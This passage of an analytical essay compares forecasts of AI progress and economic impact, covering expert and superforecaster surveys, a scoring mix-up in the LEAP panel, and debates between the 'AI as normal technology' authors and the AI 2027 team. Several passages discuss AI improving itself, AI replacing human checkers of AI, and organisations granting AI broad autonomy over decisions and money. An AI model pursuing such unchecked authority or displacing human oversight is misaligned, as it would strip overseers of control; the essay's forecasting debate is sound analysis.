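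A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Progress that used to take a year would take four months. This is a demanding threshold because the increases multiply. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, for example, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

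It also requires more than a progress multiplier of 3 as *AI 2027* uses the term, because that multiplier counts only algorithmic progress. If half of the usual growth comes from extra computing power and continues at its old pace, algorithmic progress would have to be five times as fast for total growth to triple. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a fivefold speed-up from a superhuman coder.

No single benchmark can compare a model from 2018 with one from 2028, so the organisers relied on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge the models' relative economic value. Even so, METR saw signs that some participants understood the concept differently.

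| Event | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme effects on society | above 18% | below 0.5% |

METR concluded that seeing AI compete with humans on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. The experts may have changed theirs so little because they already expected AI to be this good, or because they thought something else, such as computing power, would determine whether acceleration happens.

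But the gap closes only if AI succeeds at the projects. If we treat each median as one person's forecast and assume the superforecaster gives AI a one-in-four chance of success, a forecast of 8% now and 18% after a success implies less than 5% after a failure. The expert would stay near 20%, so the gap would grow to about 15 points.

Both groups thought that a score above the human level on METR's RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, would be weak evidence about acceleration, partly because many of them expected AI to max out the benchmark by 2027 anyway. One participant objected that the benchmark did not capture novelty and open-ended planning well. So the length and openness of the work mattered to these forecasters, as one would expect if they disagreed about autonomy.

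The organisers asked participants to assume that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. Under that assumption, the experts taking part thought it more likely than not that research would speed up threefold, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Someone who accepts the assumption but doubts the speedup must think that something other than the number of researchers limits the pace of research.

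The groups continued to disagree most about the effects on society. The four extreme events included a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year, and the organisers also asked about disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions, which widened the gap in percentage points. For example, doubling both an 18% risk and a 0.5% risk widens the gap between them from 17.5 to 35 points.

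The written reasons suggest that the gap between the two groups came partly from different views of how capable the AI would be and partly from different views of how much it would change energy use. The experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI had arrived, and that AGI would change energy use massively. The superforecasters were split over whether it meant AGI. They also doubted that AGI would change energy use that much, because of technical and physical barriers and because people would intervene.

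The events were so extreme that a person could expect AI to transform science within a decade and still think it impossible to double the world's energy consumption in twelve months. An answer below 0.5% is therefore weak evidence of how fast the superforecasters expected the economy to change.

A sample of eighteen people is too small to show much. The median of eight answers lies halfway between the fourth and the fifth, so one person's change of mind can shift it, and on several questions the participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude. The difference between 20% and 20.5% is not meaningful. The gap over extreme effects, a factor of more than 36, is harder to attribute to chance, but it could still reflect who agreed to take part. Of the eight experts, one had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant field and three others had done research in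 machine learning.

### A monthly panel

The institute had already started a much larger survey in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that asks the same people five or six new forecasting questions every month for at least three years. Over the first three rounds, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. So did 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Narayanan is a co-author of the paper.

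The panel has some advantages over a tournament. Because the organisers will repeat questions, they can see whether the same people change their minds as events unfold. They also award prizes for accuracy and good explanations, in addition to paying each expert $2,000 a year. But participants spend much less time on each question than those in the 2023 collaboration did. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a whole survey.

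About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has long taken an interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% of respondents worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and their main results hardly changed. Weighting can't help, though, if the lab employees who ignored the invitation think differently from those who accepted it.

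The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. A quarter of experts expected 9% or less, and a quarter expected 30% or more. They disagreed even more about medicine. The quarter with the highest forecasts expected drugs discovered with AI's help to account for most of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, while the quarter with the lowest forecasts expected less than 10%.

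These disagreements had little to do with profession. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy researchers, and few were statistically significant. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they differed, they expected slightly less progress.

To compare disagreement with uncertainty, the organisers asked for a range as well as a best guess on many questions. They then split the total variation into two parts:

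total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's average forecasts

If one forecaster expects 10% and another expects 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, each person's own variance is 25. Their forecasts lie 5 points either side of the average, so the variance between them is also 25, and individual uncertainty and disagreement each account for half of the total. The panel's split was nearly the same across all the questions that asked for ranges, with 49% of the variation coming from individuals' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. If the experts all came to share the same best guess, about half of the variation would remain.

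### A question about a vote

The panel's most quoted result came from a question about three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is an assistant that can write a good literature review and do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers do years of work in months or days. The moderate scenario lies in between. All three describe what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

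Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. They contrasted these forecasts with the predictions of AI lab leaders, who expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

However, the organisers had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. The critic Yarrow Bouchard spotted the mistake first. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, then showed in December 2025 why the answers to the two questions should differ.

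A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance might expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The institute scores answers by the square of the error, so this forecaster's best answer is the weighted average, 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If the institute scored the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%. Neither answer matches the 23% chance the forecaster gives rapid progress. An answer of 50% is also ambiguous. It might come from someone who gives rapid progress a 50% chance and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who expects the panel to be evenly split whatever happens.

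Probably few respondents did this calculation, since the question ran to three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading it. If most people made the same mistake and gave their own probabilities, 23% may be close to what they believed. But nobody knows how many did, so it isn't safe to treat the figure as a probability.

The institute corrected the white paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to state that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". Its researchers also defended the design, arguing that nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress", but anyone can count votes in 2030 and reward the people who predicted them. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that some people will say "rapid" whatever happens, so it is useful to have them predict their colleagues' verdict instead. Karger also pointed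 out that each of the white paper's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

The case for scoring is good, and titotal accepted it. But the institute could still have asked the simple question first, by asking for each person's own probabilities, and then asked about the panel.

Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, so respondents who expected less had no lower option. The correction did not address this. The institute replied that people were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The label is workable on that reading, but the reply also shows how differently people can interpret the same description of AI.

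### Research, reasons and dates

In November and December 2025, the panel considered AI's role in AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the organisers wanted to examine the idea that AI would cause an explosion of capabilities by improving AI. They used measures such as programming scores, data centre size and AI companies' value per employee.

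On the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The set had only 15 problems, so the difference between 14% and 33% was a handful of solutions. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

People sometimes gave similar numbers for very different reasons. The median expert expected the leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by 2030, up from $14.2 million. Some forecasters attributed high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring. Forecasters also disagreed about whether AI or the wider economy was to blame for the small share of jobs going to beginners at large technology companies.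 An organiser would therefore need the explanations to tell which camp a forecast of high valuations came from.

Forecast dates for AGI separate the camps more clearly. In April and May 2026 the organisers asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This question also depended on the panel's future judgement, but the answers are easier to interpret than those about the scenarios because it asked for a probability.

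In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave the event an 80% chance of happening. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

Without that assumption, a person with the median expert's answers would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and would not reach even odds until the late 2050s. However, these dates are for when the panel would agree that AGI exists, and AGI might exist for some time before half of a divided panel accepted it.

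The same people expected much faster progress on well-defined software tasks. The survey used METR's measure of time horizon, but with an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. The median superforecaster expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both groups expected a horizon of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed.

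The superforecasters put the two dates 19 years apart, so they seem to have thought that an AI that can reliably do a day's programming would still be far from doing every office job well and affordably. That would fit an autonomy crux, although reliability, cost and the panel's willingness to use the word "AGI" could each explain part of the gap.

Average forecasts of AI's effect on society had also risen since the summer of 2025. The organisers used a ten-level scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at level 8 and agriculture is at level 9. Over nine months, the average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% raised their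 answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

The most popular choice was level 8, which means AI would match the importance of electricity by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, so someone who chose level 8 agrees with them about the size of the change but may expect it sooner than they do.

### What economists expect from very capable AI

The institute's fullest attempt to separate AI's capabilities from their effects is a survey about the American economy, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people in the AI industry or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took each person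 eight hours on average.

Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from a list of especially well-known economists. Weighting the economists' answers by experience and region made little difference to the results.

The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress in scenarios like the panel's. Respondents gave the probability that a group of experts would choose each one as the best match for 2030. They then forecast the economy, once with all their uncertainty about AI included, and then again assuming each scenario. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% probability, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%.

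The table shows the median forecasts of annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP), averaged over the five years leading up to each date.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
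| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The extra percentage point of growth in the rapid scenario would leave the American economy about 25% larger by 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast. The economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55%, with AI responsible for roughly half of the fall, or ten million jobs. Growth of 3.5% would still be lower than the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973, and far below the 30% that some writers on explosive growth have discussed.

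This is the clearest evidence so far of a disagreement that better AI alone would not settle. In the rapid scenario, the fast forecasters are right about nearly everything they claim about autonomy and much of what they claim about experiments. Research that used to take years takes months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory. The economists assumed all this by 2030 and still expected growth rates that the country has seen before.

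Their most common explanation was that technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to show up in productivity figures. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. In the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), some economists add that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. Most of these cruxes concern institutions, but some are physical limits that faster research might not remove.

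Respondents in the top fifth for expected growth in 2030 thought AI would produce breakthroughs in science, technology and government large enough to outweigh any of these obstacles. Some doubted that GDP would still mean much, because nobody knows whether to count an economy that expands into space or whether the United States will still exist.

Respondents may not have taken the rapid scenario literally. Those who departed from it usually imagined faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics, which would mean slower economic growth than the full scenario implies. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have pulled the forecasts towards them. Some of the caution about economic effects could therefore come from doubts about what AI will be able to do, or from reluctance to forecast growth outside the historical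 range.

The economists were certainly not confident. Their typical 80% range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 1% to 7%.

### Capability or economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by extending the panel's method. They separated each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people, and also separated variation within a scenario from variation between scenarios.

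An example with two invented forecasters illustrates the idea. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Growth in this example depends so heavily on the scenario that 89% of the variance lies between scenarios. Among the economists surveyed, about 5% of the variance in forecasts of 2030 growth lay between scenarios.

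| Source of variation in economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals' uncertainty about the economy within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Individuals' uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

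Most of the variation comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between economists. About 98% of the disagreement over growth in 2030 concerns what the economy would do within a scenario, and about 2% concerns how likely rapid progress is. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quoted a summary that put the share due to disagreement about AI capabilities at 5.2%. That figure is too high, because nearly all of it reflects individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

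A rough calculation explains the lopsided result. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a 20% chance or more, and a quarter gave it less than 7%. Rapid progress would add only about 0.9 points to growth in the median forecast, so this 13-point difference in probability changes expected growth by about 0.12 points. By contrast, the middle half of their forecasts for growth under rapid progress ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, a spread of 1.6 points.

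But the share of disagreement that comes from differing views on capabilities depends on how much people think AI would change the economy. If everyone expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, the same 13-point difference in probability would change expected growth by nearly four points. Disagreement about capabilities looks unimportant here largely because most of these economists think that even very capable AI would change growth only modestly. The result describes disagreement among economists who share that view, so it can't be applied to the difference between their forecasts and those in *AI 2027*.

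Cunningham could therefore be right about the public debate. Karger and colleagues themselves note that Daron Acemoglu partly agrees with Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek about economic mechanisms, but that they apply those mechanisms to different kinds of AI. Acemoglu, an economist, expects very small gains from AI, while Trammell and Korinek have reviewed models of explosive growth.

Some technical choices also favour the economic explanation. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% when pooling the forecasts to keep a few extreme answers from dominating, but fast forecasters' answers are the most likely to exceed the cap. They also had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, because they had collected ranges only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast. As a result, a disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate counts as a disagreement about the economy.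 Merging them probably matters little, since the economists' median growth forecasts for 2030 in those two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart.

Ambiguity in the scenarios is a more serious problem. If one economist imagines AI that barely qualifies as rapid and another imagines far more capable AI, their different growth forecasts will look like a dispute about economics. Karger and colleagues think the effect was small, because the written explanations described broadly similar kinds of AI.

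Two simpler comparisons, which don't rely on splitting the variance, agree with the main result. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-average chance expected only slightly higher growth than the rest, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily. The monthly panel, which answered similar questions in February 2026, thought rapid progress more likely than the economics survey's respondents had, but made almost the same economic forecasts.

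## Debates between the normal technology authors and fast forecasters

The economists in the 2026 survey could forecast modest growth, even assuming very capable AI, without having to answer anyone who disagreed. Narayanan and Kapoor have had to defend similar views directly against fast forecasters, debating Kokotajlo, Lifland and Cotra on podcasts, on stage and in print between November 2024 and June 2026. These debates produced few probabilities, but the participants could ask each other what they meant and what would change their minds.

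### After AI can do AI research

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, Borel and Rothschild (2024) interviewed Kokotajlo and Narayanan separately for the science magazine Undark and then brought them together. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that someone would build AGI by the end of 2027. In this conversation, AGI meant AI that could do every economically valuable task on its own.

Kokotajlo expected AI to write the code for AI research within a few years, though it would still choose poor experiments. He expected companies to then train it to choose better ones, making research at least ten times faster. The AI might still be a bad lawyer or therapist, but it would soon learn those jobs too. He thought superintelligence would probably arrive less than a year after AI could write the research code, and said he would be wrong if it had not arrived by 2030.

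Narayanan agreed that there was a real chance AI would automate AI research within five or ten years, because he considered it one of the easiest kinds of work to automate and far less complex than medicine. But he saw a huge gap between an AI researcher's skills and those needed in thousands of other professions, and he expected social factors to hold back further technical progress. At the time, he thought language models were fundamentally unable to adapt as a person would if someone changed how the rook moves in chess. Kokotajlo replied that automated researchers would invent new kinds of AI that could learn on the job as quickly as people do.

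When Kokotajlo asked for a probability, Narayanan gave AGI at most a 1% chance by 2029 or 2030, and said he would find one in a million easier to believe than 50%. This puzzled Kokotajlo, since Narayanan had just called the story possible. Narayanan explained that many things would have to happen, each independently unlikely.

Whether the advances needed for AGI happen "independently" makes a large difference to its probability. If AGI requires five independent advances, each with a 25% chance, the chance of getting all five is about 0.1%. But if the first advance is an automated researcher with a 90% chance of delivering each of the other four, the chance is about 16%. Two people could therefore agree on how likely AI is to automate its own research and still differ more than a hundredfold on the probability of AGI. This part of the dispute is an autonomy crux, because it depends on whether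 an AI that can do research could learn to do messier work without much help. Narayanan also mentioned social barriers, which Kokotajlo hardly discussed, so they had only partly identified the same crux.

### Learning from failure

In their April 2025 dialogue in Asterisk magazine, Cotra and Narayanan examined how an AI would acquire those other skills. Narayanan based his speed limit on the claim that AI agents must learn from failures inside real organisations. Organisations tolerate a limited number of failures, especially expensive ones, so agents gain experience slowly. On this view, AI's abilities cannot advance far beyond its actual use.

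Narayanan thought the consequences of errors explained which agents already worked. He found OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, more useful than agents that shop online. Deep Research only has to produce text, while a shopping agent can spend someone's money on the wrong thing.

Cotra replied that simulated practice and AI companies' internal work might replace most of this experience. She suggested that ten million attempts at video games might reduce the number of real-world examples an AI lawyer needs from ten million to ten thousand. She also disagreed that AI was already very capable and merely unreliable. She thought it was superhuman at some tasks but worse than people at noticing its own errors and learning from a few examples. If those two abilities reached human level, AI might become reliable without failing thousands of times in every line of work.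 Narayanan said that a long delay was the most likely outcome but not logically necessary.

Here both sides did name the same crux, which is how much real-world practice AI needs. It is an experiment crux, but the answer depends on whether AI can correct itself and learn from very little. An AI would need the same abilities to work for long periods without human direction.

### What would change Narayanan's mind

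Cotra kept proposing evidence that might distinguish their views, and Narayanan gave unusually direct answers.

| Observation | Narayanan's response |
|---|---|
| Skills from games carry over to open-ended tasks, or developers build truly convincing simulations | Would count strongly against the speed limit |
| A small team builds an agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell | Would be very convincing, because high costs don't last |
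| Developers build a real-world skill mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client | Would be the most convincing kind of experiment |
| A model becomes fluent in a new language from a phrasebook alone | Would be fairly strong evidence that it can learn from little data |
| A general personal assistant that works out of the box appears in 2025 or 2026 | Would significantly change his assessment |
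| AI companies trust AI across many areas, letting it lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money | Would substantially change his views on much of the discussion |

Most of these observations are about autonomy, and several describe things that someone could build and test, which makes them more useful than a general promise to follow the evidence. But Cotra and Narayanan did not say how likely they thought each observation was, or how much it would change their forecasts. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate whether an observation would bring their forecasts closer together, a calculation that Rosenberg and colleagues made for their 2023 participants. People could also disagree about whether an observation has occurred, because words such as "reliable" and "general" are open to interpretation.

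Outsiders would struggle to make the last observation, because companies rarely publish how much authority they give their own models. Cotra and Narayanan both wanted rules requiring companies to disclose more.

Cotra worried most that companies would use their AI almost exclusively to improve AI and computer chips. They would sell just enough to keep going, and would not bother to perfect a personal assistant that would be much easier to build later. The public might then see little change until very capable systems suddenly appeared. Narayanan thought this unlikely, because companies need to learn from customers using their products. He also said the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual, whatever happened inside AI companies.

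That last claim is an institution crux, and both participants recognised it as a major disagreement. But what happens inside AI companies still matters to Narayanan's forecast. Cotra asked whether seeing AI companies hand over broad authority to AI would change his view of how suddenly the effects might reach everyone else, and he said this would be really strong evidence.

Cotra suggested that she and Narayanan were partly answering different questions. He was thinking about how long AI would take to reach even the most cautious users, such as hospitals and law firms. She was asking where the first explosive consequences would appear, especially from harmful uses that regulation and customers' preferences would not slow down. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar distinction in their newsletter in May 2026, writing that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt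 AI. Their case about misuse therefore depends on whether defenders can keep up, while their forecast for jobs still depends on slow adoption.

### Who will check the AI?

Kapoor met Lifland on 6 May 2025 at an event run by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy organisation. dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* reports that both agreed AGI would not arrive overnight. Both also wanted more openness about what models can do, and wanted governments to prepare for shocks to the labour market. Lifland accepted that Kapoor's slow scenario was plausible, but thought it more likely that an AI remote worker much faster than a person would soon be available.

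They disagreed about what people would do once such an AI existed. Kapoor expected many jobs to change rather than disappear, with people shifting to monitoring AI and verifying its output. Lifland thought this would be a brief transition, because AI would soon be better than people at checking other AI.

This is partly an autonomy crux, since it depends on whether AI can do the checking. But even if it can, a hospital might want a person to sign off on a diagnosis because of liability or trust. Kapoor could therefore be wrong about AI's ability and still be right that people would keep the job for some time.

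### Is most work like chess or like writing?

Kokotajlo and Narayanan debated again in June 2025, in the Limitless Podcast's *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025), moderated by Hoffman and Adams. Kokotajlo began by asking Narayanan for his own version of *AI 2027*, and in particular where it would diverge from the original. Narayanan said that 2027 would look more or less like 2025, and that larger changes would come over decades. Kokotajlo agreed about 2027, because in his scenario progress that year happens mostly inside AI companies, and the economy is transformed in 2028. An ordinary-looking economy at the end of 2027 would therefore do little to show which of them was right.

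Narayanan was reluctant to describe one future in detail because he thought human choices left too many possibilities open. His one extended example was software. If AI could write large programs with little help, companies might stop selling the same program to hundreds of customers and instead make a new one for each team. Engineers would then spend most of their time finding out what the customer wanted.

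The two then disagreed about how much better than people an AI could become. Narayanan argued that computers surpassed humans at chess because human players are limited by computation, but that most work is more like writing. A writer is limited by knowledge of the world, by how persuasive any text can be, and by the lack of agreement about what good writing is. He argued that faster thinking helps little with these limits, and that gaining new knowledge often requires experiments on people.

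Kokotajlo replied that superintelligence only had to be slightly better than the best humans at every relevant task. Narayanan asked why a slight advantage would cause a dramatic acceleration. Kokotajlo estimated that AI research would move at about 25 times the usual speed. His team had asked researchers how much slower their work would go with less computing power. If AI researchers think 30 times faster but share the same computers, they have only a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought. If that shortage made research three times slower, for example, the overall speed-up would be tenfold.

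Kokotajlo used historical comparisons to estimate how quickly AI could automate the wider economy. He pointed to American factories switching from cars to planes during the Second World War, and he thought SpaceX made progress about five times as fast as Boeing. He thought superintelligent managers might be another three to five times faster than the best human ones, so he expected them to fully automate the economy in something like a year rather than 20.

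Narayanan said this ignored the other steps in a process. A surgeon who operates twice as fast does not make the whole hospital twice as fast. People once expected the internet to make knowledge work ten times more productive by saving trips to the library, but looking up facts was only one step among many. Kokotajlo answered that his comparisons already included such bottlenecks, because SpaceX also had to test its designs, buy equipment and fix its assembly lines.

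This answer is reasonable for a single company, but SpaceX has worked within an economy whose other firms moved at their usual pace, so its success is weak evidence about how fast a whole economy could change at once. The wartime example is closer, but that change depended on government support and relaxed regulation as well as talented managers. The disagreement about output is mainly an experiment crux, and both participants addressed it directly. How quickly an economy could reorganise also depends on its institutions.

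### Capability and power

Narayanan distinguishes between what an AI can do and the power people give it. A bank could use an excellent AI to assess loans without letting it approve them. He thinks the banks, schools, hospitals and law firms that use AI will make most of these decisions, and that the caution or recklessness of its developers therefore matters less than Kokotajlo believes.

As evidence, Narayanan cited Air Canada's customer service chatbot, which gave a customer the wrong information. The courts made the airline pay for the resulting loss. He argued that if organisations are liable for even a simple chatbot's mistakes, they will have to find ways to control AI before they let it do anything more consequential. He added that one start-up was already selling insurance against chatbot errors.

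Kokotajlo agreed that capability and power can be separated in principle but expected them to go together in practice. He predicted that once companies had superintelligence, they would tell the US government that China was about to deploy its own, and the government would cut regulations to help them. He imagined Narayanan writing articles in 2028 about the dangers of trusting these systems, and the president shouting him down. He called this a prediction about politics rather than technology.

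Kokotajlo thought one crux was how cautious organisations that use AI would be. Narayanan named a closely related crux, whether firms would lose much business by supervising their AI. If most work is like writing, an unsupervised AI would be only slightly more efficient than a supervised one, and few firms would accept large risks for such a small gain. Kokotajlo thought the gain would be massive in many fields. Although this crux is about institutions, each person's answer depends partly on how far he thinks AI can surpass people.

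It also depends on what people choose to do. Kokotajlo compared superintelligent AI to an alien species slightly better than the best humans at everything, with a population that doubled every six months. Narayanan replied that people would not have to give AI the resources and independence to behave like such a species. He worried that *AI 2027* might encourage an arms race, since each country would race if it expected the other to. Kokotajlo said this was his greatest worry about publishing it, but he thought the companies were already pursuing such a future and that warning people was worth the risk.

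Both also described what would make them give up. Kokotajlo would probably retire if events reached the point his scenario describes in early 2028, when superintelligence has been built and its makers are lobbying the government. Narayanan would retire if national policy became a race to AGI, even before superintelligence existed.

This makes Narayanan's forecast harder to score than an ordinary prediction. He and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. If governments rushed to hand control to AI, the forecast of slow change might fail because people ignored Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, rather than because the two were wrong about the technology.

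### The two teams in writing

Later in 2025, Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of its arguments in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* but declined to respond point by point. They felt that the cruxes of the disagreement identified by Scott Alexander, an *AI 2027* co-author, were quite different from their own.

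**Speed of adoption.** Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that organisations making important decisions about people, such as whom to insure, mostly still used decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project replied that the boldest users, not the most cautious, would determine how fast AI was adopted. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which the share of lawyers using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. Hospitals had to buy and install earlier medical AI, but a doctor can consult a chatbot without asking anyone.

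Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people can have access to a product without changing how they work. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They also cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

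The two sets of figures measure different things, and neither shows how often AI changed a patient's treatment. Both teams recognise that institutions are a crux of their disagreement, but they focus on different ones. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better evidence about typical use, while the AI Futures Project's forecast depends mainly on early adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. Low average use among the public is weak evidence about any of these, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly excluded military AI from their original essay.

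**Limits to progress.** Narayanan and Kapoor argued that self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand testing on real roads. The AI Futures Project pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, and that an AI that learned as well from limited experience would not need decades of data. A commenter who had taught motorcycle riding objected that learners may already have much of the necessary balance and coordination, so their speed may not show how quickly an AI could learn from scratch.

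Even so, the example of the teenager is a good argument against treating the history of self-driving cars as a fixed limit. It is a weaker argument about drug trials, which can take years because a drug's effects take years to appear, however quickly the person or AI reading the results can learn. Better learning might reduce the number of trials but would not necessarily shorten each one. Both teams are discussing the same crux about experiments, but the driving example covers only part of it.

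The two sides came closest to a clear test on forecasting and persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project saw no reason for the limit of performance to be exactly at the human level. Forecasting had already improved when researchers identified superforecasters, and again when they found better ways to combine people's predictions.

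Alexander's team also argued that evolution had never selected humans for accurate forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this missed their point, because they compare AI with people who can use tools, including AI. Better AI would therefore often improve both sides of the comparison. This comparison may be fair for deciding whether people remain useful, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because an AI that easily beat an unaided forecaster might also count as one of the tools people can use.

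**Recursive self-improvement.** The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years, and calls this its key point of disagreement with the normal technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed this possibility only briefly in their original essay, arguing that AI researchers crowd around popular ideas and that automation would increase gradually. The AI Futures Project replied that its forecast was gradual too, comparing it to a steep mountain that has no sudden jumps but is still dangerous to ski down.

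In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI self-improvement is not a crux for them. They think the field is nowhere near achieving it, and that it would not lead to superintelligence anyway, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI's design. But they acknowledged in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens. That would make it a crux in the sense of a question whose answer would change their forecast, though perhaps only a little.

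Here the two sides clearly named different cruxes. The AI Futures Project mainly asks whether AI can take over AI research, which is an autonomy crux, while Narayanan and Kapoor mainly ask what would still be slow afterwards, which involves experiments and institutions. Kapoor, Kokotajlo and others later set out what they agreed on in a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). But the description of a live debate at Hard Fork (2026) suggests that the central disagreement remained the following June. Kapoor argued that AI would spread like a normal technology, while Kokotajlo thought an unprecedented acceleration was imminent.

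### Is autonomy the root of the disagreement?

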